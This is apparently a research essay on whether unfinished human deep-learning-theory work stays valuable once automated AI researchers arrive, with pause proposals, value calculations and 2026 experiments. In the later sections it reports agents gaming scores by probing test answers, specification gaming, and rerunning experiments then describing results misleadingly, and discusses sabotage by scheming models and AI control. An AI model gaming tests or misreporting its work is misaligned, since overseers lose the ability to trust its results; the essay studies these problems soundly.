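A one-year pause with automated researchers seems a better goal than a five-year pause without them, because it would achieve the same gain while being much less demanding for governments and companies. But it depends on automated researchers arriving before AI becomes too dangerous to control. Anyone who doubts this has reason to prefer the earlier five-year pause, despite its length.

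### Where governments, companies and campaigns stood in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, several AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry, though not for a long pause. In September, Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, with public support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk (Digital Journal, *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?*, 2026). On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

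In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants development to go slowly enough for them to do that. He asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that he also suggested giving the government the power to block training runs or releases.

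On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ya Libnan reports that under their proposal companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This could help slow science more than the other companies' proposals, because development would depend on evidence instead of a date. But it would be hard to write into law, because there is no agreed way yet to prove that a system's safeguards will hold, which is one of the things theorists hope to provide.

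Some politicians and campaigners want a ban. In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). World leaders at the United Nations also called for AI development to be paced and coordinated. Aguirre welcomed their calls but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*, Future of Life Institute). UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Hassabis endorsed the proposal.

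The US government was the main obstacle. President Trump responded to the September proposals by saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan an attempt to burden smaller competitors with costs only large companies can afford. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and China as following its own approach to governing AI. By early December, the US had passed no new laws to slow AI development.

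Even the delays that companies support are much shorter than the two years the slow project needs. Gaining two years would take about eight waits of 90 days, or more than 50 waits of 14 days, assuming each wait delays the deadline by its full length. A longer pause is possible but seems unlikely without a major change in US policy. Giving a five-year pause a 10% chance would raise the expected value of the slow project only from 1.0 to 1.15.

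The chance of a pause could change quickly. Garekar thought significant legislation or international cooperation unlikely until a major incident occurs, which suggests that any pause may come suddenly. Researchers already working on the science could use it from the first day, but if the field were new, part of the pause would go to hiring and training people.

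## Does unfinished research keep its value by guiding AI researchers?

In the worked example so far, a project that missed its deadline has counted for little or nothing. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that such work can still be valuable because AI systems may continue it. People can use even a hopelessly incomplete research programme to direct a capable AI's work. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

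Suppose theorists spend three years trying to define a feature mathematically. They end up with two candidate definitions, a proof that one fails for a common type of network, and a list of experiments that would test the other. An AI company that then gets automated researchers can have them run the experiments and, if the definition holds up, build an inspection method on it. Without automated researchers, people might have needed another decade to do this.

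According to Nesov, the case for seeding doesn't require long timelines to be likely, and it applies even to work that people alone could not make practical for decades. But it does require automated researchers to arrive some time before the deadline and to be able to continue a half-developed line of work. The earlier human work also has to improve what the AI systems study or how well they study it. The results then have to come in time, and people need good reasons to trust them.

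Unfinished research could still guide AI researchers if AI becomes good at research before it becomes too dangerous to control. David Manheim, commenting on the post, thought that superintelligence might be a long way off even if something close to human-level AI comes soon. Kabir Kumar objected that people too readily assume an AI able to help massively with this research won't be much of an agent itself. Someone replied that current systems aren't very agentic. That was easier to say in April 2025, before Claude and other models attacked real computer systems.

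### How much value has to survive

The retained share, $s$, puts a number on the argument. The ten years in the worked example are years of research by people, so whatever AI researchers later make of the unfinished work counts towards $s$. (A funder who has already shortened the project to allow for help from AI should not count that help again here.)

Under the early forecast, the slow project has a 20% chance of finishing in time. If it keeps a tenth of its value when it doesn't finish, its expected value is 5 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 1.4, compared with 1.0 if unfinished work is worth nothing. The table gives the results for other shares and forecasts. The fast project is worth 1.0 in every case, if it finishes in time.

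| Retained share | No chance of finishing in time | Early forecast (20% chance) | Late forecast (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The retained share matters most to people with the shortest timelines. If the slow project has no chance of finishing in time, its value is $5s$, so it is worth more than the fast project only if $s$ is greater than 0.2. On the late forecast, even a share of 0.4 adds less than a third to the slow project's value.

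The title of Nesov's post claims more than these numbers support. With a share of 0.1, moving from the late forecast to the early one still cuts the slow project's value from 3.2 to 1.4. Short timelines would leave that value unchanged only if $s$ were 1, meaning that an unfinished project was worth as much as a finished one.

A share of 0.2 is also harder to reach than it may seem, because it is the product of four factors. Nobody has good estimates of any of them, but suppose there is a 70% chance that automated researchers arrive early enough, a 50% chance that someone then sets them to work on the theory, and a 50% chance that their results come in time and can be trusted. If the human groundwork accounts for 40% of the value of what they produce, then $s$ = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.07. If all four factors were equal, each would have to be about 67% for the share to reach 0.2.

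How much the groundwork contributes is especially hard to judge because it depends on how fast the AI researchers work. Say they arrive one year before an eight-year deadline, when people have done seven of the project's ten years of work. If they work less than three times as fast as people, the project stays unfinished. If they work more than ten times as fast, they could have done the whole project in that year without the head start. Between those speeds, the theory is ready in time only because of the earlier human work. With a three-year deadline, people have only two years before the handover, and the range shrinks to between eight and ten times human speed.

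One commenter, Knight Lee, suggested as an extreme case that some ideas may need so much superintelligence to complete that early human progress on them hardly matters. An AI that could finish such a project could probably have done the early work too.

These figures ignore steps that have to happen in order, which affect what people should do first. Suppose the ten-year project has four years of serial work, as before, and AI labour later makes the parallel work a hundred times faster but can't speed up the serial steps. If people spend the next three years on serial steps, the AI researchers will need one year to finish those steps and about three weeks for the parallel work. If people spend the three years on parallel work instead, the AI researchers will need just over four years. So a group that expects to hand over its project should start with the serial steps.

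### Who will decide what AI researchers study?

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out in the discussion that groundwork helps only if AI researchers pursue it. Either a company's leaders or the AI systems they leave the decision to must choose to do so. Jurkovic thought work on a line of research would probably be wasted if the leaders didn't respect it. People who want to lay the groundwork for future research should therefore aim for credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would make AI safer. Jurkovic saw some hope that AI systems would recognise that an unpopular idea was useful and persuade the leaders, or have enough freedom to pursue it without asking.

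John Wentworth replied that company leaders are unlikely to matter much. No company was far ahead of the others, and outsiders can do the research themselves as long as one company keeps selling access to its best models. On this view, researchers should spend less effort persuading companies and more learning to use AI well.

Lucas Teixeira doubted that outsiders could keep up. Companies have far more computing power, and once AI can automate research, they will probably use more of that power on their own projects. Outsiders might work faster than before and still be too late, because the work that makes AI more powerful could speed up even more. Wentworth answered that building models and using them take different skills, so selling access to models should remain profitable. He also doubted that a lack of computing power would hold back safety research.

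Thane Ruthenis argued that access might close for other reasons. A company could stop selling a model that is too useful for cyberattacks, or find it more profitable to keep the model and start its own businesses with it. It might sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as large as that between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Ruthenis suggested that an organisation close to the safety community should arrange early access and share it with trusted researchers.

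Later events give both sides some support. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, as Ruthenis might have expected, but then opened it to the public. Many university groups could also afford some of this research. In an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine AI agents did 800 hours of work on small models for about $18,000. Much of deep learning theory also uses small networks, but outsiders would still need a company's help to test a theory on its largest models.

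Deep learning science has a credibility problem. *Quick Paper Review* describes pessimism about theory among people who build AI and academics, including some who used to work on it. According to the review, all but perhaps three or four groups of independent safety researchers gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago. The field's best advantage is that theory can make training cheaper, which gives companies a commercial reason to be interested. But companies may then direct their AI researchers to save money and leave out the questions that matter most for safety.

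### Lost value and mistaken ideas

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that giving a future AI half a paper is probably better than giving it nothing, but guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. If that means a retained share of 0.1 and no chance of finishing in time, the slow project is worth 0.5, half as much as the fast one. The slow project would be the better choice only if, when finished, it were worth more than ten times as much as the fast one. Both the factor of ten and any higher figure are guesses.

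Charbel-Raphaël put most weight on what else people could do with the time. If powerful AI is months or a few years away, time spent on theory could instead go to monitoring existing systems, improving their alignment or working on policy. Comparing the slow project with the fast one already takes this into account, since seeding has to be worth more than the fast project to win that comparison.

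The commenter also raised the possibility of motivated reasoning. People who have invested in long-term theory would like an argument that short timelines don't make it pointless. That is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The most serious warning is that if current research points in the wrong direction, passing it on could lead future AI systems to entrench its errors. Nesov's reply, implicit in the post, is that without human research to go on, people would have to trust the AI's own choice of direction more, and that choice could be wrong too. Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps focused on research methods and ways to verify results.

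AI researchers who build on a mistake in earlier research could make it harder to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers by AI agents that each provide evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rest on one unproven assumption, they could all be wrong, and people who don't realise this will be far too confident. If interpretability researchers pass on their assumption that features are directions in a network's activity, and it is false, a thousand AI-written studies based on it might be mistaken for independent evidence that it is true.

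Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect errors like this even from AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. People may also have to review far more work than they can check carefully.

It isn't clear yet whether human ideas help AI researchers. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each started in a different direction. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found no benefit from starting with ideas from human experts.

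### Does the argument apply to deep learning science?

Nesov was mainly thinking of agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents and how they should make decisions. Nesov contrasted this with language model interpretability and with AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. Both could plausibly be useful soon, so the case for them depends less on an argument about future AI.

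Deep learning science falls somewhere in between. The full theory is far off, but partial results such as μP would have some value even if no AI continued the work. How much AI researchers could add depends on how well people can check the AIs' work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The easiest research to check has a clear score to improve, such as a model's loss. Normal science is harder to check, because people also have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what its results mean, but experiments and mathematical proofs have helped them do this well. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and theories of agency.

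By this standard, agent foundations is among the hardest kinds of research to hand over, and most deep learning science is among the easier ones. Even a highly abstract theory of training can make predictions that an experiment can refute. Carlsmith likewise doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, because observations could test it.

But work that is easy to check may also need less human groundwork. If an AI can test its own scaling laws by experiment, it can discard bad ideas without much guidance. In agent foundations, no experiment will correct a bad starting point, so good human judgement could matter a great deal, but people would also struggle to tell whether the AI had used that judgement well. Nesov's argument therefore has a difficulty in both fields.

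Seeding is most promising for work that is hard to formulate but easy to test. Defining a feature could be an example, because people might need years to find a definition that captures what an inspector cares about, and an AI could then test the definition's predictions on many networks in a few days. Much of the value would come from the human work, and people could still check the AI's work.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sees this kind of formulation as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Formulation turns a vague worry into a precise question, for instance by defining deception so exactly that a test would measure the right thing. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa did not expect AI to replace human judgement about which one is right in the 18 months after March 2026. He also estimated that AI might automate well-specified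 mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than experiments. That lag may already have disappeared, since AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. The solution is weaker evidence about AI's ability to formulate questions, because mathematicians had stated that problem precisely long before.

Research that people can check is also safer to get from an AI they don't fully trust. Carlsmith considers using AI systems that may be secretly working against their developers, though he finds this frightening and would allow it only temporarily. He is more optimistic about getting safe experimental or mathematical work from such systems than safe conceptual work, because people have better ways to detect sabotage in experiments and mathematics. He would also use automated experimental research to find better ways of checking conceptual research, and only then automate more of the conceptual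 research.

Bowkis and colleagues think even experimental work contains many judgements that are hard to check. An AI that tests a model for deception has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read the results. People can easily check whether a theory predicted the loss of a large network, but they will find it much harder to check whether a method that caught deception in today's models would catch it in a more capable one. Most of deep learning science would be easy to hand over to AI, but the final step of turning it into a safety method would be harder.

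This difference could give an advantage to capabilities research, which brings the deadline closer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay argues that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, whereas measuring progress in alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Companies can also recover from most failures in capabilities research, but a failure of alignment could be permanent. If AI therefore speeds up capabilities more than safety, human groundwork would have to make up for part of the difference. Carlsmith adds more ordinary ways to fail, such as having too little time, too little computing power or too few examples of good alignment research for AI to learn from. Human research done now would help with the lack of examples even if nobody continued the projects.

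Some of the science can't be left to AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues would like to train AI on research tasks that people can check, then rely on it for tasks they can't. To do that safely, developers would have to predict how an AI will apply what it learns in one setting to another. Learning theory might provide these predictions, but people would need them before trusting AI researchers with tasks they can't check, so this part of deep learning science has an earlier deadline than the rest.

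### "AI will understand itself before we do"

Simon and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that there is little point in people building a theory of neural networks if AI will soon understand them better than people do. They answer that theory is already useful and will become more so as it develops. They also think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. Finally, they argue that anyone who cares about safety should want people to oversee AI, and that a theory people can understand would help them.

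The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* found this the weakest of the paper's replies to its critics, mainly because they doubted that current theory is useful. The reviewer's later, kinder post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, gives little support on this point. In its comments, the reviewer says μP isn't relevant to safety in itself.

Even if the reviewer is right about current theory, Simon and colleagues could be right about the other two points. People seem less likely to remain closely involved than they did when the paper came out in April 2026, because AI has since solved very hard mathematical problems with much less human help. But people may still have to decide what a theory of deep learning should explain and whether a proposed explanation is good, because deep learning theory isn't a single problem with an agreed statement.

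Even if AI made all the discoveries, people would still need to understand the results well enough to judge whether a system is safe. But people can understand a theory they didn't develop, and an AI could write one for human readers. So the need for oversight is a good reason to train people in deep learning science now, but a weaker reason to finish any particular piece of research before AI can do it.

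### What makes research easy to take up

Automated researchers can continue a project only if its written results are useful without the people who produced them. A clear problem statement helps a lot. One of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues describe is to find a solvable model of learning that is both deep and nonlinear. Theorists can already solve deep linear networks, whose weights interact in complicated ways during training but which can learn only linear functions. They can also solve kernel methods, which can learn nonlinear functions but train more simply. The problem is to find one fairly general model that combines the two. An AI given this description would know what exists, what is missing and roughly what would count as a solution.

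Many important questions in AI safety are much less clear. An AI told to find out whether a model is deceptive has to decide what deception is, and it might choose a definition that is easy to measure. People who spend a year narrowing down that question may not have a finished result, but they could keep many AI researchers from working on the wrong problem.

The commenter Mis-Understandings thought that if AI will soon be able to help, the most valuable things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can ultimately work. Deep learning science is well suited to providing these because researchers can measure everything that happens in training. But AI agents can cheat on a carelessly designed test. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents had to judge whether answers to mathematical problems were correct. One discovered that the most common answer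 to a problem was often right, so it could score well without using the method the researchers wanted to study. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good tests.

Recorded failures are valuable because they rule out whole families of ideas. In 2016, researchers showed that neural networks can easily fit data with random labels, where there is no general rule to learn. The same kind of network can therefore memorise nonsense or learn something that applies to new cases, so a theory of why networks generalise has to consider the data or the particular solution the network learns. An AI that knows this can skip many explanations that consider only the network and its training method.

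Scientists rarely publish their smaller failures, and even published work can be hard to find. The reviewer of the learning mechanics paper had missed a line of research that led to μP, probably because two different approaches were both called mean-field theory. An AI might search the literature more thoroughly, but it can't find an abandoned experiment that nobody wrote down. Groups that expect AI to continue their work should keep their code and notes, and record why they gave up on ideas.

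Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could show how useful such records are. Researchers would give AI agents the documents, meeting notes and code from partway through a project and compare how well the agents and people continue it. The project should have finished after the agents' training cutoff, so that they can't remember the answer. Running the same test without the records would show how much they add, which is almost a direct measure of the groundwork's contribution to $s$.

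They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second AI would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone, and its predictions would be better if the studies summarized the research well. Theorists could use the same method to test whether a short account of their field contains what a newcomer, human or AI, would need.

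Jurkovic recommended postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering much easier. A group studying scaling laws, for example, might work out now which measurements would distinguish two explanations, and build the large software system for collecting them later. Waiting has a disadvantage, since working software can persuade a company to take an idea seriously, but a small demonstration may be enough for that.

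Data that take years to collect are an exception, because faster researchers can't make up for a late start. The commenter avturchin gave the example of ageing research, which has to follow slow changes in the body. Most experiments in deep learning take days or weeks, and AI could repeat them later, so the comparison applies to only part of the field, such as research that uses the history of AI models. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict a new model's failures from its training setup and from the failures of earlier versions. Such a system would need records from many generations of models. Companies can start keeping these records now, including details of training that they don't publish. Automated researchers could not recover this information later if nobody had saved it.

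## Do AI researchers need human groundwork?

The calculation that gave a retained share of 0.07 used an invented figure of 40% for how much of the value of automated researchers' output came from human groundwork. In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems, and several groups tested how well AI can do research on AI. These events give some idea of whether the figure should be higher or lower.

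All these systems learned from a huge amount of published human work, so in a broad sense they all needed human groundwork. The case for seeding depends on the more specific claim that a few more years of human work on a problem, even if unfinished, would change what AI later achieves on it.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official statement of the problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

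Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on blowups as a private project, using several companies' language models. They started from an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains it, the approach builds up a flow by adding small, localised, rapidly varying corrections one after another. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially until it dominates and the next step can begin. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could produce blowups this way only with a force that was not completely smooth. In August, with a lot of help from AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that limitation for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

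Buckmaster says that people, not a language model, proposed the strategy. AI supplied much of the detailed argument, including a first proof that Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read. Without the earlier approach, the pair would probably have had no result in August. They had spent most of a year making slow progress with it, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was trying it. Of the 2026 cases, this one is the closest to seeding, because two people partly developed an idea and others used AI to develop it further.

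OpenAI solved the prize problem itself in September with much less mathematical input from people. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. They gave the versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups and encouraged them to try different approaches. They also set some easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by showing that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.

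Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. One group proved versions C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. So people chose the problems, the intermediate problem to solve first and where to put the effort, while the agents worked out the mathematics. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

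Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster has questions about how independent the agents were. He thought a model given only the problem statement was unlikely to settle on a smooth outside force within days. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. But he had not yet seen OpenAI's proof, and wrote that he was not accusing anyone.

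OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, a period that includes the August breakthrough, could not have influenced the model.

The outside force is weak evidence of copying, because versions C and D include it and OpenAI says it tried every version. The Euler result is better evidence that the agents had their own ideas, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had then solved only the version with a force. Still, Alpöge and Buckmaster's work affected OpenAI's even if no draft leaked, because a rumour about it was one reason OpenAI started. Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have solved the problem somewhat later, since it was already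 training a model that could do so.

OpenAI took agents off the other prize problems after a few days, so those problems never got the same attempt as Navier–Stokes. The effort therefore does not show that they lacked the groundwork that Navier–Stokes had.

### Other results in mathematics and computer science

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes their strategy as one of the strategies experts already expected to work. The plan is to use a computer to find an approximate flow that keeps repeating its shape at smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Mathematicians had this plan but had not managed to carry it out, and AI did much of the remaining work. The AI might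 have found the plan on its own, but nobody has tested that.

Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. From a very early look, Tao thinks it draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large areas of mathematics. If so, the AI needed decades of human groundwork, but that groundwork was very general. The proof gives no reason to think a few more years of human attempts to prove the hypothesis itself would have helped.

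The best evidence that AI can do without a human plan comes from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the result. Without their work, the algorithm would probably still exist, but other researchers would find it harder to understand and trust.

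### An experiment in alignment research

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the closest of these cases to deep learning science. Its nine AI agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The weak model, with half a billion parameters, labels the training examples and gets some wrong. The strong model, with 4 billion parameters, learns from these labels. The aim is for it to do as well as if every label had been right.

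Wen and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for it and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

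The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were, because the researchers tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones and check their score as often as they liked. But the agents found methods that worked, including several in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One treats each label from the weak model as noisy evidence of the correct answer, and uses other clues to estimate how reliable the label is.

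People supplied the question, the models, the data, the starting code and the score. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without these directions. That team improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Its agents soon settled on a few kinds of method, especially ones in which a model learns from its own predictions.

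The benefit seems to have come more from variety than from expert knowledge. In earlier trials, agents did much worse when they started with a long list of specific ideas written by Claude, partly because many of the ideas were similar. A fixed sequence of research steps also held them back. Consistent with this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later found that ideas from human experts brought no benefit. A theorist may help future AI researchers more by giving them ten rough leads in different directions than by giving them one detailed plan.

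The agents depended much more on the score, because without one they would not have known which ideas to keep. Even with a score, they cheated by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the right answers to some test questions. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat, so people had to examine the results to find out which were real.

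The methods also did not always work in other settings. The best one also worked for judging answers in mathematics and code, but another worked only for mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

### When the research is more open-ended

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could match a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper describing the method. Fable found no improvement. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain in a fair comparison of training time, and seems to have done so by copying older methods.

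Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. That suggests the human idea was useful, though Astra may also have done better because it is a stronger model. No model matched the paper, not even Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the full text. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So a written description of a good idea was not enough for these models. Working code and a record of which settings fail might have helped more.

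Other agents started with a good question but no answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, took its questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on the same questions and knew a machine had written the papers. R&D World adds that the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. The researchers could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or got stuck on one way of thinking. Groundwork could help with some of these problems. A half-developed idea can make up for a lack of creativity, and notes on failed attempts can get someone unstuck. But an AI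 with poor judgement might misuse good groundwork.

AI looks slightly more original in tests with quick feedback. The AI company Prime Intellect suspected that agents had few new ideas because they paid too much attention to solutions they found online, so it cut off their internet access. They still produced no fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined techniques like those in the existing literature. However, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable added new ideas to a record-holding solution, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. The older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small changes, such as shortening the training schedule.

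Epoch AI has tested newer models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best model, Fable 5.2, averaged 82% when staff graded it against Epoch's standard. A month earlier, the best models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had averaged 65%.

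### How much this tells us about deep learning science

These results can support two conclusions about human groundwork. If AI mostly recombines existing ideas, adding good ideas to the literature now will improve what AI can do later. If AI will soon find the main ideas itself, as it did for spanning trees, people will mainly contribute by choosing questions and checking answers.

The first conclusion fits most of the experiments in AI research, but those experiments also show that current models often fail to make good use of the ideas they have. So, as with the speed of AI researchers, groundwork makes a difference only within a certain range of ability, and fast-improving models may not stay in that range for long. The second conclusion fits the recent mathematics better, and if it is right, a half-finished proof would contribute much less.

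Deep learning science is partly like mathematics. A theorist might ask for a proof that a simplified network learns features in a certain order, and software could check the proof. AI's recent successes in mathematics are a good reason to expect it to do such work with little human help. But the proof wouldn't show whether real networks resemble the simplified one. Mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes prize problem don't have this difficulty, because the prize is for proving something about the equations, regardless of how well they describe water.

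Testing predictions on real networks is another check, though a weaker one. An AI could find a formula for the exponents of scaling laws that fits the networks it tested but fails on larger ones, much as one of the agents' training methods failed at Anthropic. In the tests by Owen and Bye, both models that had not seen the paper reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and described the results misleadingly. People would need to test the AI's formula on networks they had kept out of its reach.

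Other parts of the science, such as defining a feature or designing a test for deception, have no score to measure progress. AI's success in mathematics carries over least to these tasks, and human groundwork probably matters most for them.

People also want to understand the answers. A few days before OpenAI announced its proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A solution has little direct practical use, and much of the problem's value to mathematicians comes from what they learn by working on it. A theory of deep learning would be more useful in itself, even if people learned less while developing it.

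Live Science reports that Tao also worries researchers will stop sharing promising directions if a rumour is enough for a company to send thousands of agents after the same result. That would undermine seeding, which depends on AI researchers being able to find the earlier work. Academics who need credit for their careers have more reason to keep quiet than people whose main aim is safety, who should be pleased if a company finishes their project.

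On this evidence, the 40% in the earlier calculation looks too high for a partial solution to a precisely stated problem, and may be too low for a good definition or a well-designed test. At 10%, the retained share would fall from 0.07 to about 0.02, and at 70% it would rise to about 0.12. Even if the groundwork accounted for all of the value, the other three factors would limit the share to 0.175, which is less than the 0.2 that a slow project with no chance of finishing in time needs to match the fast one.

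## How should effort be divided between slow and fast research?

The most probable timeline isn't always the best one to plan for. In the earlier example, the early forecast gave a twenty-year deadline only a 20% chance, yet all the slow project's expected value came from that case. What counts is the probability of each timeline multiplied by *leverage*, meaning how much good an effort does if that timeline turns out to be the true one:

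$$\text{expected value} = \sum_i \text{probability}_i \times \text{leverage}_i$$

Another simplification in the example is that a project finished in time is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. Safety work probably achieves more when few other people are doing it, and preventing a disaster matters more if the future would otherwise go well.

### Leverage on three timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very likely automates AI research first, the world looks much as it does now, and AI then improves very fast. In the 2035 scenario, China has a substantial chance of leading, and governments have had a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045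 scenario, the US and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which could give people longer to use AI researchers of roughly human ability.

The note separates two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The other is to improve the future if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI. If $p$ is the chance of avoiding a takeover and $W$ is the value of the future without one, then

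$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta p \times W, \qquad \text{trajectory impact} = p \times \Delta W$$

People who favour planning for short timelines usually have $\Delta p$ in mind. The risk is higher if AI arrives soon, and fewer people are working to reduce it, so each of them can make more difference. If AI arrives later, the people working on it will have had time to gather more money and staff. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which includes many people working on AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and others would probably be working on the problem by then too, which would leave less risk for any one group to remove.

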